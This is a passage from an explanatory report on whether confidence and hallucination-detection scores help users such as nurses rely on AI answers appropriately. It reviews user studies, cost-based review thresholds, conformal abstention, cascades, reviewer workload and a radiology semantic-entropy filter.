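2. Nurses notice the indicator and understand it.
3. They rely less on answers with low scores, and no less on good answers.
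4. Their final decisions improve.

Warren and colleagues' screenshot experiment measured only first impressions. The experiments below recorded what people did.

### What a score adds to the text

A score is worth showing only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than readers already can. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence with people's judgments. In their first experiments, 122 Americans read exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates.

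The score therefore contained information that readers couldn't get from the text. But the models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are old, and some scores work less well on newer ones. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that language models remain highly confident even when clinical information is missing. If a nurse forgets to mention a patient's weak kidneys, the screen might show a reassuring score beside a dose meant for someone with healthy kidneys.

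Even with a well-calibrated score, avoiding errors can mean losing many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a scenario in which a system withholds its least certain answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, and has to discard more than half of its right answers as a result. A reader who ignored every low-scored answer would also lose right answers.

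In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A low-confidence label may therefore have less effect beside a long, fluent answer than beside a short one.

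The researchers then simulated a system that hedges when it should by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Participants also had to choose their own answers to the exam questions, but those choices were no more accurate.

### A warning needs a better alternative

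Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had little knowledge of their own to rely on when they doubted the model's answer. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

A doubtful answer can still be a better bet than the reader's own guess. If a reader overrides *n* answers, then

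change in right decisions = n × (a − q)

where *a* is the reader's accuracy on those questions and *q* is the model's. In the dose example, 95 of the 135 flagged answers are right, so *q* is 70%. Nurses who look up all 135 doses and get 98% of them right will end up with about 132 right doses, 37 more than if they had accepted the model's answers. Nurses who rely on memory and get 60% right will end up with 81, which is 14 fewer. The same warning helps the first group and harms the second.

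The hospital therefore has to make checking easy as well as show the score. A link to the relevant line of the dosing sheet may matter more than whether the warning is a percentage or a label.

### Hedges and highlights in earlier experiments

The clearest improvement in decisions comes from an experiment with 404 people in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% and 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

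This result supports the idea that expressing doubt can improve decisions, but it doesn't show that people used the hedges to find errors. The researchers assigned hedges to answers at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group did about as well on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

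Caution was also unusually helpful in this experiment because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Another group, which had no AI, got 74.2% of the questions right, more than either the group that saw hedged answers or the group that saw unhedged ones. Of the people without AI, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

When the AI is usually right, the benefit could almost disappear. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. Suppose 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, the example detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and nurses react to its flags as that group did to hedges. Their accuracy would rise by 0.05 × 0.80 × 8.4, or 0.34 percentage points, from flags on wrong answers and fall by 0.95 × 0.10 × 3.0, or 0.29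 points, from flags on right ones. That is a net gain of about five right decisions in 10,000. Nurses who had learned that the warnings were informative and could check the dosing sheet would probably gain more.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested highlighting with 400 participants, who answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. For one group, the software coloured improbable words in the advice red or pink.

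On the logic questions, people who saw the highlights kept their own answer when given wrong advice 62% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw plain advice. They also switched to right advice less often (52% compared with 66%), although that drop could be due to chance. Highlighting therefore reduced overreliance without clearly making people better at choosing when to rely on the AI, and it did not significantly change their accuracy. Across all groups, people got 46.1% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice, but they could have reached 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own first answer and the AI's.

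People in the highlighting group also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw it without highlighting.

A fixed line reminding people to verify the information was the only intervention that significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance, but only on the logic questions. Like the random hedges, the reminder could only make people more careful in general. It was also the one positive result among many comparisons. Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same disclaimer every day may learn to ignore it.

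### Marks on words and reasoning steps

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted the hedging experiment to test numerical scores. They gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were right. Most participants had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. A quarter saw no scores, and the others saw the single bar, the diagram of reasoning steps or the word-by-word heatmap. Everyone could open the AI's links or search the web.

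| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed overall | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Scores on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No form of confidence score significantly changed accuracy. Word-level marks raised agreement with the AI by nearly six points, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, although a warning should reduce agreement with wrong answers. One possible reason is that these marks leave most of an answer unmarked, and people may take the unmarked words as confirmed.

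Scores on reasoning steps led people to check outside sources less often, even though they were also less confident in their own answers. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. In a hospital, a detailed display of the assistant's reasoning could similarly keep nurses from opening the dosing sheet.

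Checking answers did not always help either. One participant reported verifying answers carefully by web search and being very confident in them, but got only half of them right. With 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

### High, medium and low labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles.

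The researchers called the confidence label calibrated on eight puzzles, where right advice was labelled high or wrong advice was labelled low. They called it miscalibrated on seven, where wrong advice was labelled high or right advice was labelled low. The other five puzzles had a medium label. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

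The labels clearly influenced people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues measured how readily people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice, using an index on which higher is worse. The index was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. A second index measured how often people who had started with a wrong answer rejected right advice. It rose from 0.54 with calibrated labels to 6.29 with miscalibrated ones, and a value above 1 means that people rejected the advice more often than they accepted it. People therefore relied more on advice with a high-confidence label and less on advice with a low-confidence one, as the argument for displaying labels requires, but they did so even when the label was misleading.

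### Why the results differ

The 20-point gain compares people's answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. No group saw the advice without a label, so the gain doesn't isolate the label's effect. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles, while the AI was right on 50%, so even unlabelled advice would probably have helped them. Averaged over the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the gain was about 12 points, and some or all of that could have come from the advice alone. Villavicencio and colleagues included a group without scores, so their study is better evidence on whether adding scores helps.

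The scores also differed in quality. On the calibrated puzzles, every right answer had a high label and every wrong one had a low label. This is stricter than the usual meaning of calibration, because it is equivalent to a detector with an AUROC of 1. No detector in the studies described so far separates answers that well in ordinary use. Villavicencio and colleagues used the scores GPT-4o mini produced, without selecting answers for which the scores were accurate. One of their participants noticed that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers".

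The task probably mattered too. A person can often check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle by working through it. Someone without medical training can't answer a question about a rare disease by thinking harder, and may not know which web page to believe. A nurse with the dosing sheet is perhaps closer to the puzzle solver, as long as the sheet covers the patient's case.

Presentation may explain some of the difference. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so a low-certainty label gave them a reason to keep their own answer. Participants in the medical study saw the AI's answer from the start. A single label is also easier to act on than a heatmap or a diagram, although the single score in the medical study did no better than the other formats.

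These explanations are hard to separate because the two studies differ in all of these ways at once. Fregosi and colleagues also acknowledge that the different labels in the puzzle experiment appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so some of the gap between 20 points and 2 may be due to differences between the puzzles. A more useful test for a hospital would show nurses the same answers with and without real detection scores, with errors as frequent as those of the hospital's own assistant.

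### Professionals who can check the advice

Clinicians have knowledge that online participants lack, so warnings could help them more, but they may trust their own judgement too much to change it. None of the experiments with clinicians below seems to have tested a detection score for a language model's answer, but several tested similar signals.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses the data, describes these as precise figures, such as a probability of pneumonia. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance.

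Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. If the same shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to suspect pneumonia, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate clues would be. A nurse could likewise give too much weight to a model's agreement about a dose if both had learned it from the same outdated guideline.

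Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists from the same research programme. Their average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of better calibration. This association was not statistically significant with another standard measure of calibration. If the pattern holds, a confidence score is most useful to people who already know when they are likely to be wrong, so giving clinicians feedback on their own judgements may help.

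Exaggerating an AI's confidence could help if people give its advice too little weight, but it is risky. Fregosi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an AI that showed too much confidence sometimes improved its users' accuracy. In their own study, however, they found that people also followed confident advice when it was wrong.

Dermatologists have relied on AI both too little and too much. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one only 10% of the time, while those who started with a right answer kept it against wrong advice 86% of the time. A warning could have prevented little overreliance in this group, but a trustworthy sign of high confidence might have helped them accept correct advice.

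Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a certainty indicator in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

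Physicians' judgments of the model's citations helped predict whether its answers were correct, although citations are not confidence scores. On questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The next table shows how physicians acted when they disagreed with the model and either they or the model was right.

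| What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians made 93 corrections and 15 harmful changes when answers appeared well supported, so following apparent support helped more often than it harmed. But they also showed little resistance to wrong answers that looked well supported. A "high confidence" label could similarly lead users to accept repeated errors that consistency scores rate as safe. The researchers didn't assign apparent support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

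*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* suggests that clinicians diagnosing autism in children may not notice when an AI tool has misled them. The clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence didn't vary with the tool's accuracy. The developers plan to show the tool's certainty beside its suggestions. It would be useful to test this with professionals, especially if one group saw the suggestions without it.

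The radiology results suggest a different use for the score, which is to decide whether a person or the AI should handle each case. Agarwal and colleagues concluded in the 2023 version of their paper that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. In the dose example, doubtful answers would go to the pharmacist, who would have to find time to review them.

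## Thresholds, abstention and human review inside a pipeline

Software that acts on a hidden detection score can release the nurse's 40 mg answer, withhold it, or retrieve more documents and try again. The hospital has to decide at which scores the software should release the answer, retry, abstain or defer to the pharmacist.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe a system of this kind for banking. If the model gives its answer a confidence of only 0.65, the software retrieves documents or verifies the answer before a customer sees it. If repeated passes produce different values for a figure in a document, a person checks it. Pesaranghader and Li argue that the action should fit the likely cause of the error. For example, retrieval helps a model that never had the current dosing sheet, but it does little for one that misread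 it.

### One question, step by step

Suppose the model writes a 300-token answer at 100 tokens a second. The check runs an observer model and a span detector in parallel, the more accurate pairing from Rathmayr and colleagues, and takes about 0.3 seconds. The times for retrieval and the pharmacist are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the dosing sheet | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
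| Write the answer | 3.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Check it, and release it if the score is low | 0.3 s | 3.6 s |
| Otherwise, retrieve further documents | 0.3 s | 3.9 s |
| Write a second answer | 3.0 s | 6.9 s |
| Check it, and release it if the score is low | 0.3 s | 7.2 s |
| Otherwise, send it to the pharmacist | 5 min | about 5 min 7 s |

If 86.5% of answers pass the first check, as in the 1,000-answer example, and half of the rest pass after a retry, nurses get an answer to about 93% of questions within eight seconds. The average wait is still 24 seconds, almost all of it due to the 7% of questions that go to the pharmacist. The hospital could have the system abstain on those questions instead and tell the nurse after seven seconds to look up the dose.

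The software should limit retries because each one gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the detector. If a detector misses 20% of wrong answers, the model keeps getting the question wrong, and the misses are independent, the chance that a wrong answer gets through rises from 20% on the first attempt to 36% after two attempts and 49% after three.

Checking before release also keeps the nurse waiting 3.6 seconds for any text, whereas streamed text would start to appear almost at once. For a 3,000-token report, the wait would be half a minute. A probe that scores each token as the model writes it, like the one Obeso and colleagues built, avoids that delay, but the nurse may read "40 mg", or software may copy it into an order, before a later flag casts doubt on it. Streaming flags therefore suit text that someone will read through before acting, while a dose is better checked before release.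 A compromise is to hold back each sentence until it passes the check.

Streaming scores can also save computation. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses them while a small model is still writing to estimate whether it will succeed. If success looks unlikely, the software stops the model and gives the question to a stronger one.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *E* the cost of an error, *R* the cost of a review and *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch. Releasing the answer costs *p* × *E* on average. Reviewing it costs *R*, plus *p* × (1 − *c*) × *E* for the errors that reviewers miss. Review is cheaper when *p* × *c* × *E* is greater than *R*, which gives the rule:

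review if p > R ÷ (E × c)

If a review costs $5, a wrong dose costs $500 and pharmacists catch 80% of the wrong doses they see, an answer should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 5 ÷ (500 × 0.8), or 1.25%. An answer that is 98% likely to be right has a 2% chance of being wrong, so it should go to the pharmacist. Leaving the threshold at 50% would make it 40 times too high.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such rules to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the costs of errors and rejections. The arithmetic is easy, but the costs can be hard to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a business would expect to lose. The cost of an error is harder to estimate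 in a hospital, where a wrong dose may be harmless or fatal. If the average error costs $5,000, the threshold for review falls to a 0.125% chance of error. Even the unflagged answers in the 1,000-answer example, about 1.2% of which are wrong, would then need review.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they do so with probability *s*, the threshold becomes (R ÷ E + s) ÷ (c + s). When *s* is 1%, the threshold rises from 1.25% to about 2.5%.

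Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use a more general rule that assigns different costs to different kinds of error. They tested it on a classifier, not a language model, that estimates whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. In their main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the reviewer is always right, the software should request a review when the classifier labels the water cool with more than a 1% chance of error, or labels it warm with more than a 33% chance of error. A hospital could similarly set a lower review threshold for answers that recommend a high dose.

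The system can also abstain, leaving the nurse to find the dose herself. Suppose this takes $20 of her time and she always gets it right. A review costs $5 plus $100 × *p* for missed errors, so abstaining is cheaper once *p* exceeds 15%. The hospital would release answers with *p* below 1.25%, review those between 1.25% and 15%, and withhold the rest without review.

### How a miscalibrated score breaks the rule

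The rule compares *p* with a threshold derived from costs, so *p* has to be calibrated even if the score ranks answers well. Suppose the detector gives a group of answers about kidney patients a 0.5% chance of error, but 5% of the answers are wrong. The software releases them all. Each review would have cost $5 and saved 0.05 × 0.8 × $500, or $20, so the hospital loses $15 per answer. If the detector instead gives a 2% chance of error when the actual rate is 0.5%, the hospital pays $5 for reviews that save $2 each.

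Low thresholds make calibration harder to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1.25% of a group's answers are wrong, the hospital would have to grade a random sample of 239 and find no errors.

On the river data, Yu and colleagues trained an error estimator on six groups of signals. It ranked errors better than the classifier's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but led to worse decisions. Its loss was equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule applied to plain confidence. The estimator had to recognise error probabilities near 1% after training on only 1,195 examples, and it sent 44% of days to review, while Chow's rule sent 31%. An older hand-written rule caught 93% of the classifier's errors, but only by sending three-quarters of all days to review. Its loss was 1.244 a day, about twice that of an automatic policy with no reviews.

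### Risk–coverage curves

An operator that can't put a monetary value on errors can start from the error rate it will accept. Coverage is the share of answers that the system releases, and risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. Moving the threshold changes both, and plotting one against the other gives a risk–coverage curve. In the 1,000-answer example, releasing everything gives 100% coverage and 5% risk, while releasing only unflagged answers gives 86.5% coverage and 1.2% risk.

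*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises risk-coverage curves by the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, and by the area under the curve, where lower is better. The area can hide differences that matter to an operator. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026), one signal had the lowest risk when the system released 50% to 60% of answers, but its curve crossed those of single-pass signals, which need less computation, near full coverage. The same signal did best on questions with a source text and worst on trivia answered from memory. An operator should therefore compare detectors at the coverage it expects to use, and on the kinds of questions its system will handle.

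### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A curve drawn from a few hundred graded answers is only an estimate, so a threshold that gave 1% risk in testing may give more in use. Conformal methods choose the threshold with a margin for this uncertainty. One version works as follows:

1. The hospital grades *n* answers from its own assistant and records their detection scores.
2. For each possible threshold, the software counts *k*, the number of wrong answers that it would have released.
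3. It picks the most permissive threshold for which (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no more than the chosen limit.

With 999 graded answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The method then guarantees that the chance that the system releases a wrong answer to a new question is at most 1%, averaged over the possible samples of graded answers. This holds for any detector, because a poor one makes the system withhold more answers.

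The guarantee covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so if the system releases only half its answers, up to 2% of those the nurses see could be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average across patients, so the error rate for kidney patients could be well above 1% if the rate for others is lower.

Some conformal methods make an answer vaguer instead of withholding it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes one by Mohri and Hashimoto, which chooses the most specific claim that still meets the guarantee. If a user asks when a regulator approved a drug, such a system might give the year but not the day.

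All this assumes that the graded cases are like a random sample of all cases, including new ones. A new ward, a new model version or a change in how nurses phrase questions can break that assumption. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows the effect on a simpler kind of threshold that depends on the same assumption. Moon calibrated P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being right, on trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The system answered 29% of them and scored worse than one that never answers. When Moon swapped the two sets of questions, the threshold was too cautious, but the system didn't score worse than never answering. If an operator can't match its calibration questions to real use, harder ones are the safer choice.

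Software can also check for unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues added a gate that measures how far a case lies from the training data and raises the estimated chance of error to at least 50% if the distance is too great. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the gate flagged every case, so experts had to review them all. Full review was the cheapest policy at eight stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. The gate also can't detect when the right answer changes but the questions don't, as when a new guideline halves a dose and the nurses keep asking the same questions.

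### A scoring rule for answering or abstaining

OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 that tests should state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and score the model accordingly. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t ÷ (1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or +0.2, and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, and should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

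The penalty is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a right dose saves the nurse $5 of work and a wrong one costs $500, the penalty is 100 and *t* is about 99%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) links this rule to the risk–coverage curve. It rescales the points so that a right answer earns 1 − t and an error costs *t*, which gives

average score = coverage × (1 − risk − t)

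Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the accuracy of the released answers exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, releasing everything in the 1,000-answer example scores 0.200 and releasing only unflagged answers scores 0.206, so the detector adds almost nothing. At 0.99, the scores are −0.040 and −0.001. The detector removes nearly all of the loss, but the hospital would still do slightly better if the assistant never gave a dose without a further check.

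Stating the threshold doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 short factual questions. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at wrong-answer penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

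A simple pipeline generated two answers, had the same model check whether they agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Under ordinary grading, with no scoring rule in the question, the same check lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Small models may hardly respond to a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. When software outside the model applied the threshold to recalibrated P(True), the share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at 0.5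 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. A hospital should therefore enforce its threshold in software rather than in the prompt.

### Cheap checks first

A cascade runs a cheap check on every answer and an expensive one only on doubtful answers. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the condition for saving money, compared with running the expensive check on everything:

cheap check's cost < (1 − share escalated) × expensive check's cost

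Ten extra samples of a short answer add at least 15 cents. Suppose a grounding check costs 0.1 cents and only the 20% of answers it escalates are sampled. At 15 cents for sampling, this cascade costs 0.1 + 0.2 × 15, or 3.1 cents per answer. If the first check cost 5 cents, the cascade would cost less than sampling every answer only if it escalated less than two-thirds of them.

These savings can reduce accuracy, because errors that the first check misses never reach the second. If the first check flags 80% of errors and the second confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 72%. The second check might have caught 90% by itself.

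The second check is also worth paying for only if it corrects the first check's errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cascade for automated grading in which a model called JEV passes its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. On one benchmark, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made the same error in 15 of those cases, so escalation could have corrected at most 60. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), skipping the stronger judge when JEV was confident saved money and lost little accuracy, but only because the stronger judge would have repeated most of JEV's errors in those verdicts. On one dataset, JEV alone beat every cascade, at about 1/650 of the cost of using Gemini.

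Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging two detectors' scores worked better than routing answers between them. With routing, a fast first stage built around the span detector settled about 54% of answers, and the observer probe's score replaced the first score for the rest. Compared with the large span detector alone, routing raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 but lowered F1, which measures the quality of the flags, by 0.026 to 0.042 even at the best threshold. Averaging the scores raised AUROC by up to 0.060 and F1 at the default threshold from 0.792 to 0.820.

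They attribute the loss to routing, which mixes two score scales. Answers settled at the first stage keep scores near zero, while the probe's scores for the others spread across the middle of the range, so no single threshold suits both groups. The comparison isn't exact, because the routed version's first stage also used word overlap and other text features. Separate thresholds for the two groups might recover some of the loss.

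Both detectors take a fraction of a second, so routing between them saves little, and an operator may as well run both. A cascade could still be useful when the second check requires new samples or a pharmacist's review, which may cost too much or take too long to run on every answer.

### When reviewers run out of time

A review rule can flag more answers than the staff can review. If the hospital group's 10,000 daily questions produce 1,350 flags and each takes a pharmacist five minutes to review, the work takes about 112 hours a day, or 14 pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. Four pharmacists on the same shifts could review 384 flags a day.

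Yu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of reviews, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving, which is p × c × E − R in the notation above. Reviewing an answer with a 2% chance of a $10,000 error saves an expected $155, while reviewing one with a 10% chance of a $500 error saves $35, so the pharmacist should see the answer less likely to be wrong first. In this order, each further review saves less than the one before.

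*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues for ranking answers by the chance of error, the likely harm, what a reviewer could do about it and the cost of review. In its own test, where reviewers had time to check 20% of answers, this ranking reduced exposure to wrong answers about as much as ranking by risk alone. It did better on another measure, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can act on.

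Waiting times rise steeply before reviewers reach full capacity. If flags reach one pharmacist at random times and reviews vary widely around an average of five minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 20 minutes when the pharmacist is busy 80% of the time, and 95 minutes at 95%. The five-minute review time in the pipeline above applies only if a pharmacist is free.

Too many flags can also cause alarm fatigue, the tendency of people who get many false alarms to pay less attention to all of them. This lowers *c* in the review rule. Suppose pharmacists review 135 flagged answers, 40 of them wrong, and catch 80% of the errors, or 32. If a stricter policy raises the flags to 300, with 45 errors among them, and the tired pharmacists catch only 60%, they stop 27 errors while reviewing more than twice as many answers. A hospital can measure *c* by adding answers it knows are wrong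 to the queue and calculating the share that pharmacists catch.

Nobody reviews errors that raise no flag, such as wrong doses that a model repeats consistently. Nurses who know that doubtful answers go to a pharmacist may also trust the released ones more. If reviewers grade only flagged answers, the hospital won't know how often the others are wrong, and it needs that data for calibration and conformal thresholds. It should therefore send reviewers a random sample of released answers too. At an error rate of 1.2%, checking 100 a day would find about one wrong dose a day, and within a month the hospital would have 3,000 graded answers to test its threshold.

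## High-risk sectors: what has been tested and what rules require

A deployment is high-risk if a wrong answer could cause serious harm that is hard to undo. The risk is greater when there is little time to catch the error, or when nobody competent checks the answer before someone acts on it. A wrong dose can do permanent damage within minutes of an injection, while a wrong date in a draft contract does none if a lawyer corrects it before anyone signs. (The EU's AI Act also has a "high-risk" category, but it depends mainly on what a system is for.)

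If an emergency nurse needs a dose within ten seconds, there is time to check the answer against the dosing sheet, which takes about 0.3 seconds, but not for a pharmacist's review, which takes five minutes or more. Waiting for the pharmacist could itself harm the patient, and the cost of the review should include that harm. With a $5 review and a $500 error, the review rule gave a threshold of 1.25%. If the delay adds the equivalent of $100 in harm, the threshold rises to 26%, and the pharmacist should review far fewer answers. The hospital would do better to show the relevant line of the dosing sheet beside every emergency dose, or to stop the assistant from giving any dose that isn't on the sheet.

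Suppose a law firm has an AI assistant summarise 2,000 contracts overnight, and a lawyer will read the doubtful summaries before anyone relies on them. In the radiology study described below, a check with 15 samples took about six seconds and cost 72 cents. At those rates, checking all 2,000 summaries one after another would take three hours and 20 minutes and cost $1,440. The actual cost would be higher because contracts are much longer than radiology questions. Speed matters less here, since the firm has all night and can run many checks at once.

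How much checking is practical depends on the time available as well as the stakes. A hospital may need a fast check for emergency doses but have time for a slower, more thorough one in an overnight audit of discharge summaries.

### A filter for radiology answers

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement between a model's answers could show when it was misreading a scan. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models that accept images and text.

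One test set had 500 images from a teaching archive, with questions divided equally among scan type, imaging plane, organ and abnormality. The other had 206 images from routine hospital examinations, each with a diagnosis that four radiologists had agreed on. Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1, then grouped its own answers by meaning. A medical student graded a separate answer to each question, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and passed uncertain cases to two senior radiologists.

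The software withheld an answer if the entropy was above a threshold. The stricter of the two thresholds was 0.3 using base-10 logarithms, which equals 0.69 on the natural-log scale used for the dose example. Even at this threshold, an answer passes if nine of the 15 samples agree and the other six all give the same rival answer. The table shows the results at this threshold.

| Questions | Model | Withheld | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
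|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching images, all 500 | GPT-4o | 39% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Teaching images, all 500 | GPT-4.1 | 25% | 63.2% | 76.1% |
| The 125 on abnormalities | GPT-4o | 91% | 13.6% | 36.4% |
| The 125 on abnormalities | GPT-4.1 | 75% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
| Hospital diagnoses, 206 | GPT-4o | 86% | 34.0% | 48.3% |
| Hospital diagnoses, 206 | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 34.5% | 45.2% |

Across both sets, the filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3% and withheld 53% of its answers. For GPT-4.1, the paper reports a rise from 54.8% to 63.8%, with 29% withheld. The 63.8% looks like a misprint for 68.3%, which matches both the combined counts for the two sets and the paper's reported gain of 13.5 points.

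These counts imply that the filter withheld 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. For GPT-4.1, the newer model, it withheld about half of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. The same threshold can therefore catch a very different share of errors after a model upgrade, and Wienholt and colleagues advise setting it separately for each model.

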